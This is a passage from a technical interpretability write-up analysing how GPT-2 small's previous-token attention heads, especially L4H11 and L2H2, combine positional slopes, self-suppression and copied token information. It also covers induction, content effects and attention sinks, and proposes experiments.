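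The same split suits the previous-token heads well. The tangent score $-K\sin(\omega(i-j))$ changes sign when $i$ and $j$ are swapped, so it belongs entirely to the skew part. It is zero for the current token, positive for later tokens and negative for earlier ones. A single QK circuit could therefore hold a recency slope in its skew part and self-suppression in its symmetric part without the two interfering at the current token. The query bias could add to either effect, as it does for the slope in the first layer. In L1H5 the skew part is comparatively small and has little effect, which makes sense for a head that ignores position. Nobody seems to have done this calculation for L2H2.

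Another way to separate the two effects is to average out the tokens, as *Positional Kernels of Attention Heads* does to estimate the kernels of later heads. An average key doesn't match any particular token, so the kernel should keep the slope and lose most of the self-suppression. L2H2's kernel should then be highest at the current token, while its actual attention is highest one place back, and the difference between the two at offset 0 would measure the self-suppression. The many local kernels in layers 2 and 3 are consistent with a slope, but the effective token count doesn't show at which offset each kernel is highest.

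*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) traces a preference for recent tokens to particular weights in a different model, which has four layers, 67 million parameters and rotary embeddings. The model's main previous-token head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The paper splits each weight matrix into a sum of matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. In the second layer, one such piece of the query weights and one of the key weights are active on nearly every token. Their combined contribution to the attention score is strongest at short offsets and becomes weak or negative at longer ones.

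Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the query piece. Attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head of that layer that had attended to them strongly, so these heads share one recency signal. L2H2 and L2H4 could also share one, as could L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. Checking this in GPT-2 small would take an extra step, because it lacks the rotary embeddings that put the offset directly into the QK circuit. One would first have to measure the extended embeddings at each layer, then pass them through each head's query and key weights to see whether the same directions produce the slope in every head.

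## How L4H11 attends almost only to the previous token

L4H11 raises the score of the previous token, whereas the earlier heads lower the score of the current one. In a plot of L4H11's scores before the mask and softmax, on a 50-token stretch of web text, the diagonal just below the main one is bright. The plot lacks the dark main diagonal that appears in the plots for L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7.

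Raising one score is a cheaper way to make a head sharp. To match L4H11's 98.8%, a head with only a recency slope and self-suppression would need a slope of about 5 and a self-penalty of about 10. (Scores in this section again include the division by 8.) Suppose a head has a slope of only 1 and no self-penalty, but adds a bonus $b$ to the previous token's score. The previous token's share is then

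$$A_{i,i-1} = \frac{e^{b-1}}{e^{b-1} + 1 + e^{-2} + e^{-3} + \dots} ,$$

and a bonus of about 5.6 is enough to reach 98.8%.

### Why the head depends on earlier layers

Giving the bonus to the right token is the difficult part. A QK circuit can easily pick out keys that match the current token, because the query's vector contains that token. But to pick out the previous token, the query's vector must also contain something that describes it.

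L4H11 could in principle find the previous token from the query's own position, but the circle example showed that this would need a gain in the thousands. It could instead use what earlier heads have already copied. The six approximate heads attend mostly one place back, so by layer 4 the residual stream at position $i$ contains a good deal of information from position $i-1$. The leading explanation is that L4H11 aggregates these copies and attends to the token they came from.

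A small calculation shows how this could turn a rough pattern into a sharp one. Take the idealised earlier head from the previous section, which gives 58% of its attention to the previous token, 21% to the token two back and 8% to the current token. Its output is a mixture of what it read, in those proportions. Suppose L4H11 gives a score of $K$ to a key when the query contains a full copy of that key's information, and a proportionally lower score for a partial copy. The score for key $j$ is then

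$$s_{ij} = K a_{ij} ,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the earlier head's attention. The previous token scores $0.58K$ and the token two back only $0.21K$. With $K = 16$ and 100 tokens to choose from, softmax gives the previous token about 98.8%.

A match of that strength is realistic for GPT-2 small, since L0H1's highest token-to-token score is about 16 after the division by 8.

Combining six heads should also reduce noise. If L2H2 attends to the wrong token at some position because of an unusual word, L3H7 may still attend to the right one. But this only helps with errors the heads don't share. All six suppress tokens that match the current one, so they all do worse when a token occurs twice in a row, and so does L4H11.

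### Two interventions

Averaging the extended positional embeddings over blocks of ten positions just before L4H11 does little harm to its attention pattern, but doing the same just before L2H2 destroys that head's pattern. A head that relied on position alone could reach only about 29% after the averaging, so L4H11 must get its precision from something else in the residual stream.

A different intervention removes what the earlier heads copy but leaves the position table intact. At every fifth position, it sets attention to the previous token to zero in all heads of layers 0 to 3. L4H11's attention pattern breaks at those positions. The query at each one still contains the vector for its position, so that vector isn't enough for L4H11 to find the previous token.

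The evidence from both interventions is a set of example plots from one prompt, with no measured attention shares. The blocking experiment also lacks a control. On random tokens, L2H2 gives nearly half of its attention to the previous token, so blocking that attention removes about half of what the head would normally write. L4H11 might fail at these positions partly because blocking makes the residual stream there unusual. Blocking a similar amount of attention to other tokens would show how much of the damage is specific to the previous token.

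### Does the query contain a position or a token?

Earlier heads could copy two kinds of information from the previous token, its position and its identity. Suppose for simplicity that they attend only one place back. Their combined output at position $i$ is then roughly

$$o_i \approx (e_{t_{i-1}} + m_{i-1})\,W ,$$

where $m$ is the extended positional embedding and $W$ stands for the weights that determine what the heads copy. Ignoring LayerNorm, this output adds the following to L4H11's score for key $j$:

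$$o_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} \approx \underbrace{e_{t_{i-1}} W\, W_{QK}\, e_{t_j}^{\top}}_{\text{token matching}} + \underbrace{m_{i-1} W\, W_{QK}\, m_j^{\top}}_{\text{position matching}} + \text{mixed terms} .$$

In position matching, the query at position 417 encodes position 416, and the head attends to the key at that position. In token matching, the query encodes the identity of the previous token, say "kettle", and the head attends to a key whose token is "kettle".

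The blocking experiment can't distinguish between these because it removes both signals. Information moves between positions only through attention, and only forwards. No token lies between positions 416 and 417, so information from 416 can reach 417 only if a head attends directly from 417 to 416. Once the heads in layers 0 to 3 can't do this, the query at 417 contains neither a copied position tag nor the identity of the previous token.

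The averaging experiment favours token matching. The extended embeddings come from a text of one repeated token. They include any position tag that an earlier head copies forward, because such a tag changes along that text. Averaging them should therefore blur both the copied tag in the query and the key's own position, which would ruin position matching. The argument isn't conclusive, because the earlier heads behave differently when every token matches the current one. Some fine position detail may survive the averaging in ordinary text.

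If positions lie on a smooth curve, position matching also has a geometric problem, because comparing a copy of $p_{i-1}$ with $p_j$ gives the same flat peak as comparing a rotated $p_i$ with $p_j$. Some heads in layers 1 and 2 write position tags, but these are unlikely to help. Adler and colleagues found that the tags also follow smooth curves, and that removing them affects attention less in deeper layers.

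Token matching can't be the whole mechanism either. The 98.8% figure comes from sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. In the second half, the previous token always has an identical copy 100 places further back. A head that matched only tokens would divide its attention equally between the two, and its average score would be about 75%. The head must therefore also have some preference for recent tokens.

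This preference can be weak. Even if L4H11 attended perfectly in the first half, it would need to average at least 97.6% in the second. That requires an attention score 3.7 higher for the nearer copy than for the distant one, or a slope of only 0.04 per token. Ordinary text is harder, because a word such as "the" may recur after 15 tokens. The head would then need a slope of about 0.25 per token to give the nearer copy 98% of the attention.

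L4H11 therefore seems most likely to use both, with coarse position narrowing the choice to a stretch of text and token identity selecting the key within it. This would fit the result in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* that the position features in L4H11's queries and keys each cover 10 to 20 positions. If so, L4H11 should make mistakes in the averaging experiment mainly where the previous token has another copy in the same block of ten, since position could no longer separate the two copies.

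### How to separate the two hypotheses

The simplest test is to look at L4H11's scores before the mask and softmax, which requires no intervention. If the head matches tokens, these scores should be high for every copy of the previous token, including distant ones. For example, at a query that follows "the", each "the" in the text should score higher than the tokens around it. If the head matches positions, this pattern should not appear.

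A stronger test combines a query from one text with keys from another. The original text contains "lamp" and, eight tokens later, "kettle boiled". A second version replaces "kettle" with "lamp". The test computes L4H11's attention at "boiled" using the query from the second version and the keys from the original. If the head matches positions, the query still carries the position of the previous token, so the head attends to "kettle". If it matches tokens, the query now carries "lamp", so attention moves to "lamp", eight tokens before "kettle".

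We can also keep the token and change the position. To do this, we remove five tokens near the beginning of the original text, take the query at "boiled" from this shorter version, and again use the original keys. The query still carries "kettle", but all of its position information is five places too low. Attention should move five places further back if the head matches positions, but stay on "kettle" if it matches tokens. A shift this small should hardly change coarse position.

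| Test | Position matching predicts | Token matching predicts | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block attention to the previous token in layers 0–3 | pattern breaks | pattern breaks | breaks |
| Average the extended embeddings before L4H11 | pattern breaks | pattern mostly survives | little change |
| Inspect scores at other copies of the previous token | no effect | raised scores | none |
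| Use a query from a text with another previous token | attention stays | attention moves to a copy of that token | none |
| Use a query whose position is five places too low | attention moves back by five | attention stays | none |

Both query swaps need to be run on many texts, because changing the previous word also changes what the first layers compute at "boiled". Using random words would reduce this problem, since they rarely form a phrase with the next word.

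The method in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) could also help identify which earlier heads supply the signal. Given a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends, the method calculates how much each earlier head contributes to the attention score, and whether through the query token or the key token. On 256 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, most earlier heads contributed little to a given score and a few contributed a lot. If L4H11 is an aggregator, a trace from it should lead to L2H2, L3H7 and similar heads, mainly through the query token.

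A quicker check uses the weights. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* measures the overlap between the 64 directions that one head writes to and the 64 that another reads from. The score ranges from 0 to 64, and would be about 5.3 for two random sets of directions in GPT-2 small. An aggregator's query should score well above 5.3 with the outputs of the six earlier heads. A high score wouldn't show whether the signal is a position or a token, but a score near 5.3 for all six would be evidence against aggregation.

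### What the weights contribute at one word

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) provides the most direct look at L4H11's weights. It splits each of GPT-2 small's 72 attention and MLP weight matrices into 6,144 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A gate switches each component on or off at every token, with an average of 32 on per matrix. The paper labels components by the tokens that activate them, such as names.

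Cao and colleagues analysed why L4H11 attends from "went" to "John" in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They calculated how much each pair of active components, one from the query weights and one from the key weights, contributed to the attention score. The four largest contributions came from the four pairings of two query components with two key components. They call these four components dense because each is active on every token of the prompt except the first. The next largest contributions came from pairing a key component for names with each of two query components for tokens that follow a name.

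Removing either group changed the attention pattern considerably and weakened attention to the previous token at many positions. At "went", removing the name components had the larger effect, even though the dense ones contributed more to the score. This may be because of softmax. The dense key components are active on every key but the first, so they may add partly the same amount to all those keys' scores, and an equal addition doesn't change how softmax divides attention among them. The name components raise the scores of only some keys, so more of their contribution affects the attention pattern.

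The name components support the aggregator account. The gate for L4H11's query weights depends only on the residual stream at the current token, just before layer 4. A component can therefore switch on after a name only if earlier layers have already recorded at "went" that the previous token was a name. The pairing also resembles token matching, since the query contains a description of the previous token and the key contains a description of its own token.

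But the match is between categories, not individual tokens. "Mary" is also a name, so this pairing should favour both names and can't by itself explain why the head attends to "John" rather than "Mary". The rest of the preference could come from position or from more specific token information that the components don't isolate. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their components are too broad, but they found one specific to "John" in the part of L4H11 that copies information.

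The dense components might supply the position information. Both are active on all 13 tokens of this prompt, but on only 8.5% and 23.2% of tokens in ordinary text. If they switched on at random at those rates, the chance of either being active on 13 tokens in a row would be negligible, so something these tokens share must activate them. It could be that they are all near the start of a text. The training sequences had 512 tokens, so components active only on the first 44 and the first 119 positions would have almost exactly these frequencies. This is a guess, but plotting each gate against position would quickly confirm or refute it.

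This analysis covers only one pair of words in one prompt. Cao and colleagues also ranked contributions by absolute size, so the ranking doesn't show which pairings raised the score for "John". Repeating the analysis on random tokens would be more informative, because no broad category such as names could then account for most of the score.

### One sharp head or many

The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied distributes the task differently. Several of its heads share a recency signal, which comes from a query component that matters on 96.7% of tokens and a key component that matters on 99.8%. Because that model uses rotary embeddings, a constant query and a constant key are enough to favour recent tokens. They are not enough in GPT-2 small, which uses absolute positions, and L4H11's components are active much less often.

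The heads in that model also read largely different parts of the residual stream, overlapping about as much as random weights would, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that several heads together may carry more information about the previous token than one could. L4H11 is also limited in this way, since it can copy at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. The approximate heads in GPT-2 small may therefore carry details of the previous token that L4H11 leaves out, as well as helping L4H11 find it.

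A few very selective heads among several weaker ones may be a common arrangement. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counts eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, nine in OLMo 1B and eight in OLMoE, compared with three or four induction heads per model. The top three selectivity scores in Pythia 1B are about 100 million, 1 million and 770. The top two in OLMo are about 10,000 and 654. These scores aren't shares of attention, so they can't be compared with L4H11's 98.8%. They also don't show that the sharpest heads aggregate the others, because all three models use rotary embeddings, which let a head find the previous token without help from other heads.

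### What induction needs from L4H11

Induction requires a record of the preceding token at every position, because there is no way to tell in advance which words will recur. Adler and colleagues describe this as writing first and reading later. Heads such as L1H0, L2H3 and L2H5 write the records by the same rule at every position, and induction heads later look up the relevant one.

Suppose a less precise head gives 58% of its attention to the previous token and 21% to the one before that. In "violet kettle boiled", it would write a strong trace of "violet" into the residual stream at "kettle" and a weaker one at "boiled". An induction head whose query matches tokens preceded by "violet" would then match both positions. L4H11 writes almost nothing from two places back, so "kettle" is much easier to distinguish from "boiled".

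Cao and colleagues trace this record to an induction head, L5H5, in the Mary-and-John prompt. At "went", L4H11 writes a component that marks a token as following a name. This component contributes strongly to one with the same meaning in L5H5's value weights, which determine what L5H5 copies. L5H5 attends from the second "John" back to "went" by pairing a query component for names with a key component for tokens that follow a name. Removing this pair eliminates the induction pattern. Again, the components represent only the category of names, and the decomposition found none for tokens that follow "John" in particular.

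Redirecting L4H11's attention tests whether the model uses the head's record of the previous token. In one experiment, the prompt makes GPT-2 small repeat a string in which "turtle" follows "ninja". The model normally predicts "turtle" with a probability of 99%. The intervention makes "pirate", another word in the prompt, attend to "ninja" as if "pirate" had followed it, and doubles the head's output. The model then predicts "pirate" with a probability of 65% and "turtle" with 26%. Without the doubling, the redirection changes the probabilities very little.

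The need for doubling suggests that other heads supply much of the same information. Let $a$ be the strength of L4H11's record of "ninja", as the induction heads read it, and let $b$ be the combined strength of all other records. Normally "turtle" has $a + b$. After the redirection "turtle" keeps only $b$, and "pirate" gets $a$, or $2a$ with the doubling. If the stronger record wins, then the two results together imply

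$$a < b < 2a ,$$

so L4H11 supplies between a third and a half of the total. This is a rough estimate from one prompt. It assumes that the records simply add up, and that doubling the head's output at every position has no other important effects.

The ablations by Wang and colleagues suggest a similar share. With only their 26-head circuit working normally, removing L4H11 reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" by about 44%. Removing L2H2 reduced the lead by about 0.82 logits on its own but only 0.44 once L4H11 was gone, so about half of L2H2's effect depends on L4H11. This would be expected if L2H2 helps induction both directly and by helping determine where L4H11 attends, though it could also mean that the two heads partly duplicate each other.

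The same experiment limits how much L4H11 can depend on the full set of earlier heads. Of the six heads that supposedly feed it, only L2H2 belongs to the 26-head circuit. The outputs of the other five were replaced with averages, yet L4H11 still made a large difference. Either L2H2 alone provides enough of a signal, or the averages preserve some of it, which is possible because the test sentences follow a few fixed templates.

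Later heads can also read from L5H6, whose output overlaps with induction heads' keys as L4H11's does. *Measuring Affinity* finds that L4H11's output also overlaps strongly with the keys of many other later heads, so it is probably used for more than induction. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* confirms that GPT-2 small processes the Mary-and-John sentences along redundant paths.

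This redundancy makes it easy to underestimate L4H11. If removing or redirecting only this head barely changes the prediction, the model may be using the other records. A better experiment would redirect L4H11 and the six earlier heads together, without doubling anything. If "pirate" then became the most likely word, those six heads would account for most of the missing signal. If "turtle" remained the most likely word, the signal would have to be coming from elsewhere, and L5H6 would be the obvious head to redirect next.

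## When token content overrides position

Every attention score depends on which tokens stand at the two positions as well as on the positions themselves, and a single score doesn't show which of these decided it. There are several ways to separate them. One can keep the positions fixed and change the tokens, compare ordinary text with random tokens, put the same token in two places, or calculate the content and position parts of a score and compare their sizes. (Scores here again include the division by 8.)

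### The same token twice in a row

Self-suppression lets heads such as L2H2 find the previous token, but it also makes them miss that token when it is identical to the current one, because both then get the penalty. With the slope of 1 and the self-penalty of 3 from the earlier example, attention changes as follows:

| Key | All tokens different | Previous token same as current | One token repeated throughout |
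|---|---|---|---|
| current token | 8% | 18% | 63% |
| previous token | 58% | 6% | 23% |
| two back | 21% | 48% | 9% |
| three back | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| all earlier tokens | 5% | 10% | 2% |

When a token immediately repeats, the previous token's share of attention falls from 58% to about 6%, and the share of the token two back rises to about 48%. Only immediate repeats have this effect. In "over and over", the matching token is two places back, so the penalty reduces attention to that token instead, and the previous token's share rises to 73%.

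The last column describes the text that researchers use to measure extended positional embeddings. Every key in that text has the same penalty, so the penalty cancels in the softmax and only a recency slope remains. Early heads therefore attend mostly to the current token, which they don't normally do, and their output becomes part of the measured embeddings.

Immediate repeats are common in web text because GPT-2's tokenizer usually turns the blank line between two paragraphs into two identical newline tokens.

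Repeated tokens also make the self-penalty easy to measure. In the example, the previous token normally gets 2.7 times as much attention as the token two back. After the repeat it gets 0.135 times as much. This is a 20-fold drop, and the natural logarithm of 20 is 3, the penalty we started with. The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio of attention between two keys, so the result doesn't depend on the rest of the text. The new token may have its own effect on the score, so one would have to average over many tokens. Nobody seems to have published this measurement for L2H2 or similar heads.

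L4H11's attention pattern on a 50-token stretch of web text is almost perfectly regular, but it also has a visible break where a token repeats the one before it. This is expected if L4H11 finds the previous token by using what earlier heads copied, because those heads have mostly copied the wrong token. Using the shares from the middle column in the earlier aggregation example, with a match strength of 16 and 100 tokens to choose from, would give about 94% of L4H11's attention to the wrong token, the one two back. The published plot has no measured shares, but this prediction is easy to check at paragraph breaks.

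### Which nearby tokens the first layer prefers

In the first layer, we can calculate the effect of content without running the model, because the six-term split separates the token–token score from the position scores. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary by their token–token score. For "iens" in L0H7, the top two are "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top tokens include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". In L0H4, "sap" also ranks first for "iens", and "Liber" ranks first for "tarian".

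To test whether this holds beyond hand-picked examples, they compared the rankings with counts of adjacent token pairs in OpenWebText. The measure is the AUROC (the area under a curve of true against false positives). Here it is roughly the chance that a token which really does come before "iens" in the corpus outscores one picked at random from the vocabulary. A value of 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. Averaged over all current tokens, the twelve heads score as follows, shown with the kernel shapes that Gibson found:

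| Head | Mean AUROC | Positional kernel |
|---|---|---|
| L0H7 | 0.88 | local |
| L0H11 | 0.81 | nearly uniform |
| L0H6 | 0.79 | slowly decaying |
| L0H0 | 0.73 | slowly decaying |
| L0H4 | 0.69 | local |
| L0H3 | 0.63 | local |
| L0H10 | 0.62 | slowly decaying |
| L0H2 | 0.55 | slowly decaying |
| L0H8 | 0.44 | slowly decaying |
| L0H1 | 0.40 | slowly decaying |
| L0H9 | 0.40 | slowly decaying |
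| L0H5 | 0.29 | nearly uniform |

Preferences for likely neighbours and for nearby positions are evidently separate. L0H11 has the second-highest AUROC but almost no positional preference. L0H3 is as local as L0H7 but has a much weaker preference for tokens that form a pair with the current one.

L0H7 combines position and content. In an idealised local kernel with an effective token count of five, the previous token gets 22% of the attention. If "sap" has a content lead of 3 over the other tokens, its share rises to about 85% when it comes just before "iens". The same "sap" 20 places back would get only 0.2%. Position lowers its score by about 0.4 per step, so a lead of 3 can make up for only seven or eight steps. Position therefore limits the head to a short stretch of text, and content strongly influences which token it picks there.

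A lead of 3 is plausible for L0H7, whose token–token scores run from about −4.4 to 3.9. If those extremes are four standard deviations from the mean, the standard deviation is about 1, which is more than twice the positional difference between neighbouring tokens.

L0H7 also favours some tokens whatever the current token is. Kamoda and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.68 between a token's bias score in this head and its frequency, so rare tokens tend to draw more attention. In L0H1 the correlation is −0.31. Spearman correlations compare only ranks, so they don't measure how many points a rare token gains. Rare tokens also tend to have longer embeddings (the correlation between frequency and the variance of the embedding is −0.63), so LayerNorm leaves them with a slightly weaker position signal.

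In L0H1, the duplicate-token head, identical tokens score so highly that position matters only for choosing among copies of the current token. With a regular slope and an effective token count of 50, a copy ten places back would get about two thirds as much attention as the current token, and a copy 100 places back would get about 2% as much.

The position terms of L0H7 and L0H1 both favour recent tokens, but calling both heads positional for that reason would be misleading. The label describes which part of the text L0H7 reads, though it doesn't predict which of the last few tokens will get the most attention. In L0H1, position is only a tie-breaker. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that the account is incomplete even for L0H7. A single-token word has no pieces to join, so something should switch the joining off, and they leave open how the weights do this.

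### Swapping tokens while positions stay fixed

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas et al., 2025) defines a formal test for whether a head attends by position or by content. The test keeps one query fixed and shuffles the keys before it. The head acts positionally if the score at each position stays the same whichever key is there, and symbolically, meaning by content, if each key keeps its score wherever it moves.

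They prove that a head can't do both unless its scores are all equal. Let $\delta^{\text{pos}}$ be the change in the score at a fixed position when a different key moves there, and $\delta^{\text{sym}}$ the change in a key's score when it moves to a different position. Averaged over all shuffles and all positions,

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \;\le\; \overline{(\delta^{\text{pos}})^2} + \overline{(\delta^{\text{sym}})^2} ,$$

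where $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is the variance of the scores in the row. If both kinds of change are small, the scores must be nearly uniform.

The simpler version used for real models swaps two blocks of text and compares the attention to each block before and after. Each head gets a positional score and a symbolic score, both cosine similarities, and the two have to be read together. For example, if a head gives 58% of its attention to one block and 21% to the other, and each position keeps its share after the swap, the head's positional score is 1 but its symbolic score is still 0.64.

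Urrutia and colleagues ran this on Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models, all of which use rotary embeddings. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, early heads were more positional and late heads more symbolic. The prompt listed 256 people and their favourite colours, and the balance also depended on which person the question was about. Symbolic behaviour predominated for the first person, and the scores gradually reversed towards the last. There seem to be no published scores of this kind for GPT-2 small.

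Applying the test to GPT-2 small unchanged would be meaningless, because every head in every layer would count as purely symbolic. With rotary embeddings, position enters the score separately from the key's vector. In GPT-2 small, the vector already contains position, so shuffling the vectors moves the positions along with the tokens. In the first layer, this can be fixed by shuffling the token embeddings and leaving the rows of the position table in place. For later layers, one could subtract the extended positional embeddings before shuffling and add them back afterwards. One could also shuffle the words of the text and run the model again, but that would change the earlier layers' outputs too.

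With that correction, the test is closely related to comparing the sizes of the score terms. In the first layer, the score within a row is nearly a sum $P_j + E_{t_j}$ of a position part and a content part. In a random shuffle, each position is equally likely to receive any of the keys, which gives

$$\overline{(\delta^{\text{pos}})^2} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(E), \qquad \overline{(\delta^{\text{sym}})^2} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(P) .$$

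The comparison is therefore between the variance of the content part and that of the position part, and the result depends heavily on which keys are included. Suppose the idealised local head, with its slope of about 0.4 per token, has content scores with a standard deviation of 1. Over 500 keys, the position part has a standard deviation of about 58, so the head looks almost entirely positional. Over the nearest five keys, the position part's standard deviation is only about 0.6, so content has the larger effect. The second comparison is the relevant one because the head gives the nearest five tokens 87% of its attention before content is counted. For a previous-token head, the swaps should likewise involve the previous token and its close neighbours, because exchanging two distant blocks hardly affects where the head attends.

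### Previous-token heads that skip a word

Some heads with high previous-token scores attend further back when a particular kind of word appears there. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) studies four heads in GPT-2 small that Ryu and Lewis (2021) identified as attending from verbs to their subjects. If the layers are numbered from zero, as the heads are, two of the four are L2H9 and L3H6, which are both among the ten heads with the highest previous-token scores on random tokens.

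Subjects most often come directly before their verbs, so a head that always attended to the previous token would find the subject fairly often by accident. Ryu and Lewis therefore counted a head as a subject–verb head only if its largest attention weight fell on the subject at least 10% more often than this. L2H9 and L3H6 met this criterion, so they must sometimes skip the word before the verb and attend to a subject further back. They could do this without using grammar. In "the violinist has also played", the words between subject and verb are very common, and a head that generally attends more to rarer words would skip them too.

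Timkey and Linzen then tested whether this attention affects the model's predictions. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with "blooming" if the subject is the flower or "made" if it is the bed. They forced all four heads to attend from "is" only to "bed", the word directly before it, which in effect made them perfect previous-token heads at "is". They scored the predictions from 0, where the model treats "bed" as the subject, to 1, where it treats "flower" as the subject. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject.

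They also compared forcing attention onto the subject with forcing it onto the other noun, both for these four heads and for random sets of four other heads. On the paired continuations, the random sets had the larger effect in 12% of resampled comparisons, too often to show that the subject–verb heads are special. On the full distribution of next words, the random sets had the larger effect in 3.5% of comparisons. Content can evidently draw the attention of L2H9 and L3H6 away from the previous token, but the model doesn't depend much on the result, presumably because it has information about the subject elsewhere.

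L6H8 is a more doubtful case. It scores well on random tokens but seems to move content in set phrases. Adler and colleagues searched 600,000 tokens of web text for the places where the head's output was hardest to predict, and listed eight of them. In four, the previous token gets the most attention. For example, "the" attends to "say" in "to say the least", and "a" attends to "and" in "two and a half". Three are phrases such as "as quickly as I could", where "could" gives 56% of its attention to "as", presumably the nearer one, two places back. In the last, the head gives 64% of its attention to the first position.

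Half of the places chosen for being unusual still follow the previous-token pattern. In those places, the output may be unusual because of the information that L6H8 copies, since by layer 6 the vector at "say" contains a good deal about its context. The "as" phrases are better evidence that content changes where the head attends, but there are only three of them.

Adler and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by how predictable their average output is, which gives indirect evidence about L6H8's usual behaviour. A head that reliably attends one place back is easy to predict, because its average output reflects which tokens usually come before the current one. L2H5, L2H3 and L1H0 deviate from the prediction by less than 0.1, compared with 0.255 for L6H8. This suggests that L6H8 is less regular on web text than its score on random tokens implies. However, part of its deviation comes from its input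 vectors, which depend more on context than those of the earlier heads, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

L7H11 is a third example, and its behavior depends on the prompt. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation (2023)* examines how GPT-2 small continues series such as lists of numbers, and finds that L7H11 acts like a previous-token head. At the end of the prompt, however, its strongest attention seems to run from words outside the series to members of it. When numbers alternate with other words, the previous token is often also the latest number, so these prompts can't show whether the head is following position or content. One of its inputs is L1H5, a head in which "cat" attends to "dog" but not to other copies of "cat". That input would be consistent with L7H11 responding to related items. L7H11 also isn't among the ten highest-scoring heads on random tokens, which counts against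 a purely positional explanation.

L4H11 has components that respond to names, but these don't necessarily make it attend to the wrong token. In the one example studied, the name was the previous token, so content and position favoured the same key.

### How often does content win?

No published study counts how often content draws these heads away from the previous token on ordinary text. We can estimate it from the size of the previous token's positional lead. Let $\ell$ be its lead over the token two back, and suppose that the content scores of the two tokens vary independently with standard deviation $\tau$. If they follow a normal distribution, the token two back scores higher with probability

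$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\ell}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the three idealised heads used so far, this gives:

| Idealised head | Lead $\ell$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| local, like L0H7 | 0.4 | 28% | 39% | 44% |
| slope and self-suppression, like L2H2 | 1 | 8% | 24% | 36% |
| bonus for the previous token, like L4H11 | 6.6 | about 0 | about 0 | 1% |

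The range of L0H7's token–token scores suggests a $\tau$ of about 1, so content would reverse the order of these two tokens in roughly two rows out of five. This is consistent with its position terms matching its average attention well, because reversals in individual rows largely cancel out in an average. Real text would change this fraction somewhat. When the previous token is the first half of a split word, content strengthens the positional preference.

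L2H2 and the similar heads in layers 1 to 3 have no published value of $\tau$. Their patterns on web text are untidy, so content probably decides a fair number of rows, perhaps between a tenth and a third, but this is a guess from the table.

The evidence for L4H11 is better. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that, on random tokens, the head gives the previous token 98.8% of its attention on average, so that token's share can fall below one half in at most 2.4% of rows. On other prompts, the head's largest diagonal average is about 100 times the second largest. If the second largest is for offset 2, the head can give most of its attention to the token two back in at most about 2% of rows. A blank line every 100 tokens would produce about half that many failures from repeated newlines alone. Content therefore seems to override position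 very rarely in L4H11, apart from immediate repeats.

A direct count would compare the same heads on web text, on the same text with its tokens shuffled, and on random tokens. Shuffling keeps token frequencies but breaks up phrases and words that span several tokens, so the difference between the first two would show the effect of real neighbours. The difference between the last two would show the effect of token frequency. Adler and colleagues have shuffled contexts this way, but they measured the model's predictions rather than its attention. Shuffling raised GPT-2 small's loss by only 0.2 on random tokens but by 2.5 on web text, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 12. The same runs would supply most of the missing figures if they also recorded each head's share of attention on the previous token and, whenever that token ranked second, which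 token ranked first.

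## The start of the text, the end of the window and beyond

Nobody seems to have measured L4H11's attention across the whole 1,024-token window. Most of the evidence about how GPT-2 small handles position comes from short texts or from a single place in the window:

| Measurement | Query positions covered |
|---|---|
| previous-token scores on random tokens | 1 to 199 |
| score plots for L2H2 and L4H11 | a 50-token stretch |
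| attention-sink interventions | 20 to 39 |
| position tags from layers 1 and 2 | 8 to 191 |
| first-layer attention on web text | 500 |
| positional kernels of all heads | 512 |

We therefore can't tell from published data whether "one back" works equally well at positions 2, 500 and 1,023. L4H11's average of 98.8% doesn't rule out failures even at the start of a text, because two complete failures in 199 rows would lower it by only one percentage point.

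The missing plot is easy to make by running the model on a few hundred sequences of 1,024 random tokens, with no token repeated within a sequence, and averaging $A_{i,i-1}$ separately for each query position instead of along the diagonal. It should also include the attention to the current token, to the token two back and to the first position, to show where the attention goes when the head misses. At query position 1 the previous token is also the first token, so those two curves can differ only from position 2 onwards.

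### The attention sink

Near the start of a text, the first position is the main one that competes with the previous token for attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* attributes this to the first MLP, the key weights and the query bias. The first MLP turns row 0 of the position table into a vector with very large values in a few coordinates. In almost all layers, the key weights and the query bias combine to give those same coordinates the most weight. The bias term of the score, $b_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}$, is therefore very high for the first position, and equally high for every query.

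The same paper tests this on 300 texts (ordinary sentences, maths problems and code), each cut to 40 tokens. It measures how much attention tokens in the second half of each text give to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 3 to 10, counting from zero. This average includes L3H3, L3H7 and L4H11.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| none | 0.563 |
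| replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| remove the first token's embedding | 0.561 |
| remove the whole position table | 0.099 |
| set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| zero the key weights for the three largest coordinates | 0.367 |
| zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

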